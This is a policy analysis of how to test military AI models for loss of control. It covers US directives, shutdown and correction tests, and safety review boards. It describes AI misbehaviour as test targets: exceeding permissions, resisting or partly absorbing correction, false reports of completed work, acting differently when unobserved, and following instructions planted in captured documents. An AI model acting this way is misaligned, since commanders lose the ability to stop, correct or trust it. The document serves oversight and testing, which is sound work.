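The headquarters model could pass every legal test and still be hard to stop. Legal tests don't require anyone to change the model's orders halfway through a job, shut it down, or check whether its account of its own work is true. American policy already calls for some of these checks. Directive 3000.09 sets out detailed tests of control but applies only to weapon systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 applies to all the AI that American national security agencies adopt, but leaves officials to work out the tests.

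### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012, aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders didn't mean to attack. Several of its rules deal with loss of control, though it doesn't use that phrase. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Operators need a display that shows what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also call for a way to deactivate any system that shows "unintended behavior".

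Under the directive, almost anything can count as a possible cause of failure, including coding errors, jamming, enemy hacking and mistakes by the crew. The armed forces have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but they aren't expected to eliminate failures, because they could do that only by never firing. The directive gives no figure for acceptable levels, and the department's research chief oversees work on minimum thresholds.

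In the United States, weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator generally face an extra check that considers control and legality together. Three senior officials must approve them before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials verify that testers used realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. They also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have finished their review.

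The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need, and several kinds of weapon are exempt, including some operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against a mass attack. A system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, might well qualify for that exemption, although the Army would still have to test it. Outsiders also can't check how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

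The directive's rule on changes suits language models better than most rules on repeating legal reviews do. After a weapon's first operational trials, testers must check that later changes haven't degraded its "critical safety features". If testers had listed the refusal of certain orders among those features in the original trials, nobody could treat its removal as a minor change.

### What NSPM-11 means by "controllable"

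The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, tells agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines each word in a single sentence.

| Word | Definition, in short | Example for the headquarters model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | On a normal day, it assigns drones to the missions that officers asked for |
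| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still does so when reports contradict each other |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Engineers can train it to put one kind of mission first |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and outcomes, and correct it as needed | Staff notice that it has sent a drone the wrong way, and recall it |

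The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this standard precise. The definitions are clear, but a tester couldn't pass or fail a model on them because they contain no numbers. Controllability is the opposite of loss of control except that it has no time limit, so a headquarters that took four hours to recall its drones could argue that it had taken corrective action.

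A ministry also needs to test who can steer a model, not just whether anyone can. A supplier that removes a model's refusals shows that people can shape its behaviour, but this is limited reassurance because a hostile technician could also shape it, for example by retraining the model to ignore one brigade.

The memorandum also orders agencies to make sure no company can disable a model the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a supplier from quietly changing how often a model refuses. But it also prevents the supplier from switching off a misbehaving model, so the forces need a way to stop it themselves.

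The White House gave the Department of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No updated version appears to be public, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. Congress may know more, because the department must by law tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

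Standard test methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials had to submit them to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director for review before any publication. Some may stay classified. Keeping the exact test cases secret makes sense, because a supplier that knew them could train a model to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the list of behaviours tested or to the pass marks.

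Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum is more cautious than its predecessor. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that it drops the earlier requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as a move towards caution. Under the order, companies can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Both have a point, because the White House removed procedures but added a broad requirement for testing. Whether the new policy is stricter depends mostly on the test methods.

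Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, was worried by the directive's short deadline. He asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the previous update, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to put reliability first.

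### Software that the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, or autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. If the Pentagon classed the headquarters model as office software, the directive would require no tests. If it classed the model as part of a weapon system, the testing rules would apply, since the directive mentions software that cues and prioritises targets. But the weapon would count as semi-autonomous because an officer selects each target, so it wouldn't need senior approval.

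Because the directive excludes unarmed vehicles, it would not cover the surveillance drones that the headquarters couldn't recall, or the model that planned their routes.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people wrongly read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so it could also cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. The paper proposes making this explicit. Its proposed definition would still exempt the headquarters model as long as an officer approved each target. Elsewhere, the paper says the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include the model. This broader scope is more useful for preventing loss of control, but it would need limits to exclude weather forecasts.

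Some lawmakers want to fill the gap. A House subcommittee has called for controls on software used for operational planning, target development and recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These tasks make up much of the headquarters model's work. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, without defining them.

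A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". But according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's requirement for human judgement means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive's wording supports this reading, since it defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human action. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that somebody will be able to stop a system just because a policy requires human judgement.

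### Staying within the task

NSPM-11 applies to the headquarters model however lawyers classify it, but testers need measurable criteria for "controllable", such as whether the model stays within its task and permissions.

Engineers can test for loss of control on a copy of the headquarters network with simulated drones and messages. They might ask the model to update an enemy brigade's position from intelligence reports, and leave a working password for the drone software in one of the files. The model has no permission to move drones, but moving them would get the answer faster. The engineers count how often the model uses the password, first when its instructions forbid using it and then when they only list what the model may do. They should run the test with the network's access controls off, to see what the model attempts, and again with them on, to see what the controls block.

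In Drinkall's simulated crises, models struck civilian targets without orders from any officer, which suggests that the test is worth running. Even if violations are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of actions a model takes. If a model exceeds its permissions in one action out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a shift of 500 actions.

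The testers should also plant instructions in the material the model reads, such as a line in a captured document telling it to forward its files. An enemy could do the same, and a model that has learned to refuse very little may be more likely to follow them. Testers should count how often the model requests permission for actions it is already allowed to take. A model that requested permission before every step would never exceed its authority, but staff would soon start approving its requests without reading them.

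A good result covers only the opportunities to misbehave that the testers thought of. If the real network has a forgotten connection to another headquarters, a test on a copy of the network without that connection won't show what the model would do if it found one.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

A shutdown test should interrupt the model in the middle of its work, when it has the most to undo. Testers can change its objective, withdraw a permission, pause it or shut it down, trying each early in a task and again when the model has almost finished. They should measure the time from the order to the last effect outside the model, because stopping the model may not stop what it has started. For example, if it has already sent forty assignments to the drone software, the drones will keep flying after the model is off.

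The laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight used a strongly worded goal, so they are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary service. Testers could learn more by using the ministry's real instructions, then adding pressure in stages, such as a deadline or a message that the commander is waiting.

The people responsible for stopping the agents also need testing. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including enough time to react. Suppose one officer supervises 30 agents and needs 20 seconds to find and stop each one. The last agent will keep working for ten minutes after the officer decides to stop them all. A single switch for the whole group would solve this if it also stopped any agents that the first 30 had started.

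An enemy might also try to use the off switch. If anyone on the network can stop the model, an intruder can disable the headquarters with one message. But if stopping it requires three signatures, the stop may come too late. The better arrangement lets many people stop the model and only a few restart it.

A model that halts whenever somebody asks has shown that it cooperates, but it might still be able to continue if it refused. Testers must therefore also cut its network access without asking it and confirm that its actions cease. If the cut-off works, the model's cooperation matters less in an emergency. It still matters for small corrections, because operators won't want to disconnect a headquarters model each time it misreads a map.

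### Reporting its own actions truthfully

Monitoring often depends on a model's own account of its work. An officer who sees "all twelve reports checked" will probably move on to the next job. Engineers test whether such statements are true by comparing them with a log that the model can't edit.

Some of the tasks should be impossible. For example, the testers might disable a map service and ask the model to confirm ten positions with it. The model should report that the service didn't work. Suppose the testers give the model 200 tasks, 50 of them impossible, and it claims to have finished 5 of the impossible ones. A commander needs to know the rate of false claims on the impossible tasks, which is 10%, rather than the rate on all tasks, which is 2.5%.

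Ratings from officers can't replace this comparison, because officers might prefer the version that misled them most convincingly, as the earlier experiment with human feedback suggests.

A false report misleads the officer whether it is a lie or a mistake, so testers don't have to decide which it is. The distinction matters to the engineers who have to fix the model. They can show the model its own log and ask again. A model that corrects its report may only have lost track of what it did, while one that repeats the false account has a more serious fault.

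Testing whether a model reports accurately works only for claims that somebody can check. Engineers can verify whether the model opened a file, but they would find it much harder to verify that a two-page summary of 400 intercepted messages left out nothing important. A model that reports its actions accurately could still write a misleading summary.

### Behaving the same when it seems unobserved

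All these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in service as it does in testing. Some developers already treat this as uncertain. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, including the ability to recognise an evaluation or a monitor and adapt to it.

The basic test gives the model two versions of each task. In one, the instructions mention that an inspector will read the log. In the other, nothing suggests that anyone is watching, although the engineers record both. If the model exceeds its permissions more often in the second version, its good behaviour depends partly on signs that it is being watched.

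Detecting small differences takes many tasks. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of observed tasks and 5% of unobserved tasks, testers need nearly 300 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 of each.

Finding no difference is inconclusive, because the model might recognise both versions as tests. Simulated headquarters tend to be too neat, with complete reports and no everyday chatter. The ministry can reduce this problem by running the model alongside a real staff for several weeks, giving it copies of their messages and using software to record its proposed actions without carrying them out. Even then, the model might be able to tell that its actions have no consequences.

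### Testing the version that the forces will use

A supplier may offer test results for its public model, or the government may have some from a voluntary review before release. Those results are for a model that still refuses some requests and perhaps has no access to drones. The ministry is buying an edited model with different instructions and tools, and probably different filters. A tendency to take shortcuts may do little harm in a chat window, but it can lead the model to move aircraft when it has access to the scheduling software.

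The ministry should run the same tests on the version of the model that existed before its refusals were removed. If both versions ignore one order in fifty, removing the refusals didn't cause the problem and restoring them won't fix it. If only the edited version ignores orders, the supplier can try a lighter edit. FitzGerald and colleagues found that stronger edits did sharply more damage to military skills, and testers could try several strengths to check whether the same is true of obedience.

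The comparison between the original and edited models is easy to get wrong, because a model can't misbehave during a task it refuses. Suppose testers set 1,000 military tasks. The original model refuses 600 and exceeds its permissions in 4 of the other 400. The edited model attempts all 1,000 and exceeds its permissions in 10. The edited model commits more than twice as many violations, but both models break the rules in 1% of the tasks they attempt.

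Both figures are useful. The commander will have to deal with ten violations instead of four, whatever the cause. But to find out whether the edit changed the model's conduct, testers should compare the two versions only on the 400 tasks that both attempted, since the tasks the original refused may also be more tempting. They could also include many tasks that no model is likely to refuse, such as planning fuel deliveries.

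### Whether removing refusals raises the risk

It is not clear whether a model that does not refuse requests is more likely to escape its operators' control. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test for this, and the research on the side effects of fine-tuning may not apply to abliteration.

Suppressing refusals could plausibly cause harm, because it might make a model more likely to deceive, and because a model that doesn't refuse would be more likely to obey an order to hide its work from monitors.

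Removing refusal training could also improve control in some respects. If training a model to decline requests also makes it more likely to resist or delay some corrections, such as being redirected in the middle of a task, removing that training might make the model easier to manage. This is as speculative as the argument for harm, and both effects could occur in the same model. A ministry can't settle the question in general, but it can find out for its own model by testing versions with and without refusal training.

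### Six failures in *The Controllability Trap*

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes tests specifically for military AI agents. It describes six ways commanders could lose control and suggests a measure for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it | Average gap between intended and actual meaning over a set of test orders |
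| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's correction | Largest gap between their levels of confidence in any key assessment |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | Running total of scores for irreversible actions, with a limit |
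| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed report |
| Cascade severance | One faulty agent makes the others defensive until operators lose the group | Share of agents that respond and behave consistently |

Sahoo converts each measure to a score, normally between 0 and 1, and takes the lowest as the overall quality of control. As this score falls, software outside the agents restricts what they may do, first to reversible actions and finally to a fixed safe behaviour. Using the lowest score is better than averaging, which would let five good results hide a complete failure to accept correction.

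In an invented example, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data, which leads three of them to infer that an important target is nearby. The commander tells them to disregard it. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall score drops to 0.58, so the software limits all the drones to reversible actions. The commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and the mission returns to normal 22 minutes after the false data arrived.

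The paper's best idea is the absorbed correction. A simple shutdown test would miss the third drone's fault, because the drone acknowledged the order and partly obeyed it. Sahoo also suggests testing agents during operations with small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands. This would help show whether a model that accepted correction in trials still does so in service.

The measures need work. For a large correction, such as aborting a mission, Sahoo requires the actual change to be at least 90% of the intended change. If testers measured this by counting drones, an abort would pass even if one drone in ten still attacked. The score used during operations also ignores overreaction, so if an officer asks for a quarter of the drones to move and all of them do, the response is scored as perfect.

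The average for misunderstood orders could be just as misleading, because an agent that understood 99 orders perfectly and took the hundredth to mean its opposite would score 0.99. The limit on irreversible actions has a similar weakness. Sahoo gives each drone in the scenario a budget of 5.0, and a fully irreversible action uses 1 of it. By itself, that budget would allow five such actions before the drone had to pause, so the ministry should also require approval for any single action above a certain irreversibility score.

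Some of the measures record the wrong thing. The time since the last report doesn't show whether the report was true or whether anyone understood it. Measuring the gap in confidence between agent and operator counts disagreement as a loss of control, even when the agent is right, and an officer could improve the score by adopting the agent's opinion.

The invented mission also converts correction ratios to scores inconsistently. At the start, a ratio of 0.92 gives a score of 0.92, but the third drone's ratio of 0.4 later gives 0.67. If Sahoo had used the first method for both, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, on the edge of a level at which each action needs explicit approval. The scoring method could therefore determine whether the mission continued.

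Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real agents, that they could overload operators, and that an enemy could deliberately lower the scores to restrict the drones. The six failures make a good checklist for designing tests, but a ministry shouldn't adopt the formulas or pass marks until somebody has tried them on working systems.

### Whether the risk is speculative

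Sceptics can point out that much of the evidence for loss of control comes from laboratory experiments, often ones that researchers designed to provoke it. Sahoo's scenario is fiction, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst cases are. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Sceptics can argue that if people are accountable for the results and can switch the system off, special tests for disobedience distract from ordinary engineering.

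Chin and colleagues mention a more philosophical objection, that people never had control of AI and so can't lose it. This matters little to a commander who can no longer recall a drone.

Delay also carries risks. *Defining Autonomy* warns that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. The same paper says that nobody has yet fielded autonomy that works from start to finish without human help, which makes the race look less urgent. It recommends measuring how autonomous systems fail and trying them out in exercises, which could easily include tests for loss of control.

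Events outside the laboratory partly answer the sceptics. According to Klare, the Trump administration reconsidered its hands-off policy in part because of evidence that advanced models had circumvented guardrails. Klare names no specific incident, so this is better evidence of what worried officials than of how often models do this.

The war in Iran is a more concrete but less clear-cut case. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It also cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. NOTUS doesn't show that AI chose the school, and a strike that officers authorised on bad information isn't a loss of control in the sense used here. But the strike weakens the claim that human responsibility is enough, since the people responsible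 for it did not stop it.

The sceptics are right that nobody knows how often a military model would ignore a correction or misreport its work. Stix and colleagues, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, grade losses of control by severity and duration. A ministry could start by testing for the mild, short ones, which are easiest to reproduce in a simulator. If the headquarters model obeyed every one of 3,000 independent orders to stop, its failure rate on orders of that kind would probably be below 1 in 1,000, and the sceptics would have evidence for their view. If it ignored thirty, the ministry would find out before giving the model access to real drones.

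## Who could run a review that covers loss of control

Someone has to test the model for loss of control, judge the results and keep the model out of service if it fails. The lawyers who review weapons are obvious candidates, because they already examine new equipment before forces use it. But they are trained to judge whether a use is lawful, and a headquarters also needs to know whether it can stop the model.

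### Essential but insufficient

In July 2026 Goussac and Liivoja argued that legal reviews of military AI are essential, both as a legal duty and as a way for states to reassure each other. They also argued that the reviews are insufficient, because four features of AI limit what they can achieve: its breadth, constant revision, uncertain reliability and dependence on industry.

Armed forces use AI for so many tasks that a reviewer may need to consider more than the law of war. Human rights law may apply to a system used outside armed conflict, and the law on self-defence may apply to one that informs a decision to use force. A review can go out of date when a system is constantly revised, and trial results are less dependable when a system is opaque. Goussac and Liivoja add that companies may withhold information from reviewers to protect trade secrets or because they fear liability or classification.

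They think states can adapt their reviews to these features, but even an adapted review can't create a standard. Because each state reviews its own systems, the reviews don't help states agree on what the law means.

The lack of a standard is the hardest of these problems for a review of loss of control. A ministry could hire engineers to help its lawyers and require access to test data in its contracts, but it would still have no standard to test against. An official responsible for safety first has to set a limit, such as how quickly staff must be able to recall an unarmed drone.

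### Three possible reviewers

A ministry could widen the lawyers' review to cover loss of control, create a technical safety board that must also approve the model, or send the model to an outside body such as a national AI institute.

| | Wider legal review | Technical safety board | Outside institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on law, weak on testing models | Engineers and operators, if the ministry can hire them | Strong on models, weaker on military operations |
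| Access to the model | Whatever the buyers put in the file | Full, if the contract requires it | Often depends on the supplier's consent |
| Independence | Separate from the buyers, but under the same minister | The same | Greatest from the ministry, less from suppliers |
| Speed | Slow if lawyers must commission every test | Fast with a permanent staff and test network | Fast on public models, slow on classified uses |
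| Power to stop deployment | Strong only if the use is unlawful | Strong, if approval is compulsory | None, unless a law grants it |

Widening the legal review is the easiest change, and it would work best in a country like Sweden, whose reviewers already include weapons researchers. But the dispute over what counts as a weapon would remain, so an official could avoid the tests by classing the headquarters model as office software. Legal privilege could also prevent engineers elsewhere in the forces from seeing a safety warning in a lawyer's confidential advice.

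An outside institute would be harder for a minister to pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test companies' models, so their staff can compare one model with many others. But to test the headquarters model properly, the staff would need security clearances, the edited version of the model and copies of the tools it operates.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has the security clearances for such a review. It also has a key role in the American government's voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. But the NSA is part of the defence department, so it wouldn't be an outside body, and suppliers can decline to join a voluntary programme.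 *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House is also working with companies on secret safety measures. Some lawmakers call this approach ad hoc.

A technical board is the best of the three to make the final decision. It could examine any model able to operate other software, regardless of the model's legal classification, and its members would know how the headquarters works. Its main weakness is that they would serve the minister who wants the model. Armed forces have accepted that weakness for decades in the boards that check explosives and nuclear weapons.

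### What a munitions board demands

In 1967 an accidental rocket launch on the deck of the American aircraft carrier *Forrestal* started a fire that set off bombs and killed 134 sailors. The Navy then set up the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which examines munitions before they reach the fleet.

The team that wants to field a munition must present its evidence to the board. Engineers heat the munition quickly and slowly, hit it with bullets and fragments, shake it and drop it from 12 metres, and record whether it burns, bursts or explodes. Under a separate standard, each fuse must have at least two independent safety features and no more than a one-in-a-million chance of arming by accident before launch.

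Some risk always remains, and a named person has to accept it. Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, engineers rank each hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. A programme manager may accept a low risk, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept a high one.

The same standard already covers software. It ranks a program by how much control it has over dangerous equipment and requires more thorough analysis and testing as that control grows. The headquarters model would rank fairly low if it only displayed proposals, and near the top if it assigned armed drones without an officer's approval. This ranking is more useful for safety than asking whether the model is a weapon.

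Safety boards may also see equipment earlier than lawyers do. A Navy board apparently did with the Raufoss bullet, but a single case is weak evidence.

### How nuclear weapons pass

American policy requires "positive measures" to stop an accident from causing a nuclear explosion, prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without authority, and keep weapons secure. Before a nuclear weapon system enters service, a safety group studies the weapon, the aircraft or missile that carries it, and the crew's procedures together. The group then proposes safety rules for the crews and studies the system again after significant changes.

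Since 1968, the target probability of an accidental nuclear explosion has been less than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Engineers can't demonstrate such low probabilities through trials, because they would need about three billion trials without an explosion to show that a weapon meets the one-in-a-billion target.

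They rely mainly on design instead. Devices called strong links block the electrical signals that would set off the bomb unless the links receive a particular coded pattern. Weak links are parts the bomb needs to explode, and designers choose ones that will fail in a fire before the strong links do. Engineers had learned not to depend on a single safeguard. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and an engineer who later studied the accident concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

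A ministry can't prove that a language model will never exceed its orders, but it can design the surrounding system in the same way. It could route the model's drone commands through separate software that the model can't alter and that requires a new code from an officer for each mission. It could also program the drones to fly home if they lose contact, so that jamming would end a mission instead of leaving the drones out of control for four hours.

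Other parts of the nuclear approach apply less well to AI models. The government owns the bomb's design and rarely changes it, whereas a supplier may own the model and change it every two months. Unlike a bomb, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an enemy may be able to persuade it to do something. Crews almost never use nuclear weapons, so a year's delay does little harm, but staff may want to use a language model every minute.

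Even a long-established safety regime needs enough staff. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports that staff losses have reduced federal checks on how securely sites keep nuclear material. These checks are separate from weapons certification.

### The shrunken test office

An American safety board would probably draw on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over faulty weapons and made it independent by law, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Warren, a Democrat, opposes Hegseth's changes to the testing office.

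In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law didn't require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126 (20 of them vacant) to 30. Hegseth estimated that the cut would save $300 million a year, and said that redundant work was slowing the delivery of good weapons.

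The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The office has since recovered a little. GAO's breakdown by team, which starts from a lower total of 89 posts, shows a rise from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The cyber team, whose skills are probably the most useful for testing a language model, had 9 posts, down from 10 before the cuts, and the land warfare team had 5, down from 19.

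The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had ended or merged. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Senator Warren's office. Staff told GAO they were worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. The office has also removed its annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

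The office's statutory independence did not protect its staff. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, but according to the letter, the department has not complied. A law creating a safety board should therefore guarantee a minimum staff as well as independence. It should also let the board decide whether forces get a model, a power the test office has never had over the weapons it reports on.

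### A board that waives requirements

If the safety board existed only in department policy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive the need for its approval. The January memorandum lists certification as well as testing among the "blockers", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth said that month that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

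In principle, the board could waive many of the tests required by Directive 3000.09, and even the department's rule that lawyers must review weapons, because both are policy, not statute. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum doesn't mention compensating controls, such as monitoring a system more closely when a test has been waived. No list of the board's waivers appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how it has used this power.

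Some waivers would do little harm. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start from scratch, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. Courtney, a Navy officer, wants a standing procedure for accepting another service's tests, because the Barrier Removal Board handles obstacles one at a time after they arise. Waiving the only test of whether a model can be stopped would reduce safety far more than waiving a duplicate test. Congress could require that test by statute and let the board decide when to waive duplicates.

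### Weights, licences and test data

The supplier of the headquarters model may control its weights, its training data and the terms for testing it. Courtney notes that commercial licences can restrict a product to particular programmes, users or environments. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Testers can't confirm that unless they know what the supplier trained the model on.

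Most tests of control don't require the model's weights. Testers can give the model tasks, interrupt it and record what it does while it runs on the supplier's machines, as long as the supplier guarantees that the version won't change during the tests. They need the weights, or the supplier's help, to examine the model's internal activity or to confirm exactly what an edit changed. A safety board could therefore accept not having the weights, but it would need to test the version that the forces will use.

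The ministry has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants AI systems thoroughly verified before the government awards a contract. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf criticized the four contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave AI companies in 2025. She said testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than those awards allowed, and that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military systems.

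Courtney proposes that every model come with an "AI bill of materials", a file listing the models it was built from, its training history, its licences and its results in simulated attacks. With this file, the board would know which original to compare an edited model with.

### What Congress has required and proposed

American law already requires some assessment. The 2026 defence law ordered the Pentagon to form an assessment team by June 2026, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The team must finish its methods by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Suppliers will probably have replaced most of the models now in service by then.

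A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a headquarters model with 400 users would not count. Congress also did not set passing scores, and a bad result would not automatically keep a model out of service.

The same law created a committee of senior officials to write policy on the risks of advanced AI. The committee could set limits on loss of control, but it has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed.

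A newer bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report worrying behaviour. This information would help a safety board, but the bill would not require companies to test their models, so a company that had never looked for evasion would have little to report.

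The defence bill for 2027 is further along. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor, according to POGO, a watchdog group. In September the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text. Basumallik and colleagues say the House version would require the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate version has more detailed rules. Neither version appears to create an independent body that could block a language model.

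Campaigners were still asking for more in late October, when the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Separately, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### The cost of delay

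Hegseth's case for speed deserves a serious answer, because a slow review can lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would save one soldier a week by sorting casualty reports faster. An eight-week review would then lead to eight deaths. Suppose the model also has a 5% chance of having a fault that would kill 40 people before staff stopped it. Even a perfect review would prevent only two deaths on average, so on these figures the ministry should skip it.

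But the delay does this much harm only if the forces have nothing else to use. If the model already in service saves four-fifths as many soldiers as the new one would, an eight-week wait would mean 1.6 more deaths, and the review is worth doing. Testers can also start before the purchase. In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help plan new programmes and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the thirteen recommendations and partly with five, but by August it had not acted on any of them, according to Warren's letter.

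Approving uses in stages reduces the delay further. Sorting casualty reports doesn't require control of drones, so the model could start that job within days while the board examined the more dangerous uses. Courtney proposes three levels of approval, and the headquarters model would need all of them.

| Use | Courtney's level | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Low risk | 72 hours, with automated checks |
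| Helping analysts with intelligence | Mission support | 15 days, if another service has already certified the model |
| Proposing targets | Safety-critical | No fixed limit, with a full assurance case |

Because these levels depend on the task, they can understate the harm a model could do. For example, a model used to summarise documents might also be able to send messages. The ministry should therefore base each stage on what the model can access as well as on its stated purpose. Engineers would connect the drone software only after the board had approved that stage.

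Courtney would also return approval authority to the separate services if a new joint certification board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. This would encourage the board to work quickly, but a service that disliked the board could delay handing over test data until it missed a deadline.

In some emergencies, a dangerous use of the model can save lives, such as when a headquarters under attack needs it to assign interceptor drones immediately. A senior commander should be able to approve such a use in writing without waiting for the board, much as a senior official signs for a high-risk munition. Each approval should last only a few days.

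### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary legal review, a weapon usually passes if the lawyers find no rule against it. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system, who must write an argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. The Pentagon's testers use the similar term "assurance case", but Courtney reports that each service decides how much evidence is enough.

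For the headquarters model, the main claim might be that staff can recall any drone within two minutes. The ministry would then have to show that staff notice a wrong move within one minute, that the recall order goes out within the next minute, and that the drones receive it despite jamming. If nobody has tested the recall link under jamming, the case fails, even if the model has never misbehaved and no critic has proved that it is dangerous.

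Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see which safeguards depend on each other. If the alarm fails once in 50 times and the cut-off once in 100, they should fail together once in 5,000 times, provided their failures are independent. But if they run on the same network, a single fault could disable both. The board should ask for evidence that they are independent, as nuclear engineers do.

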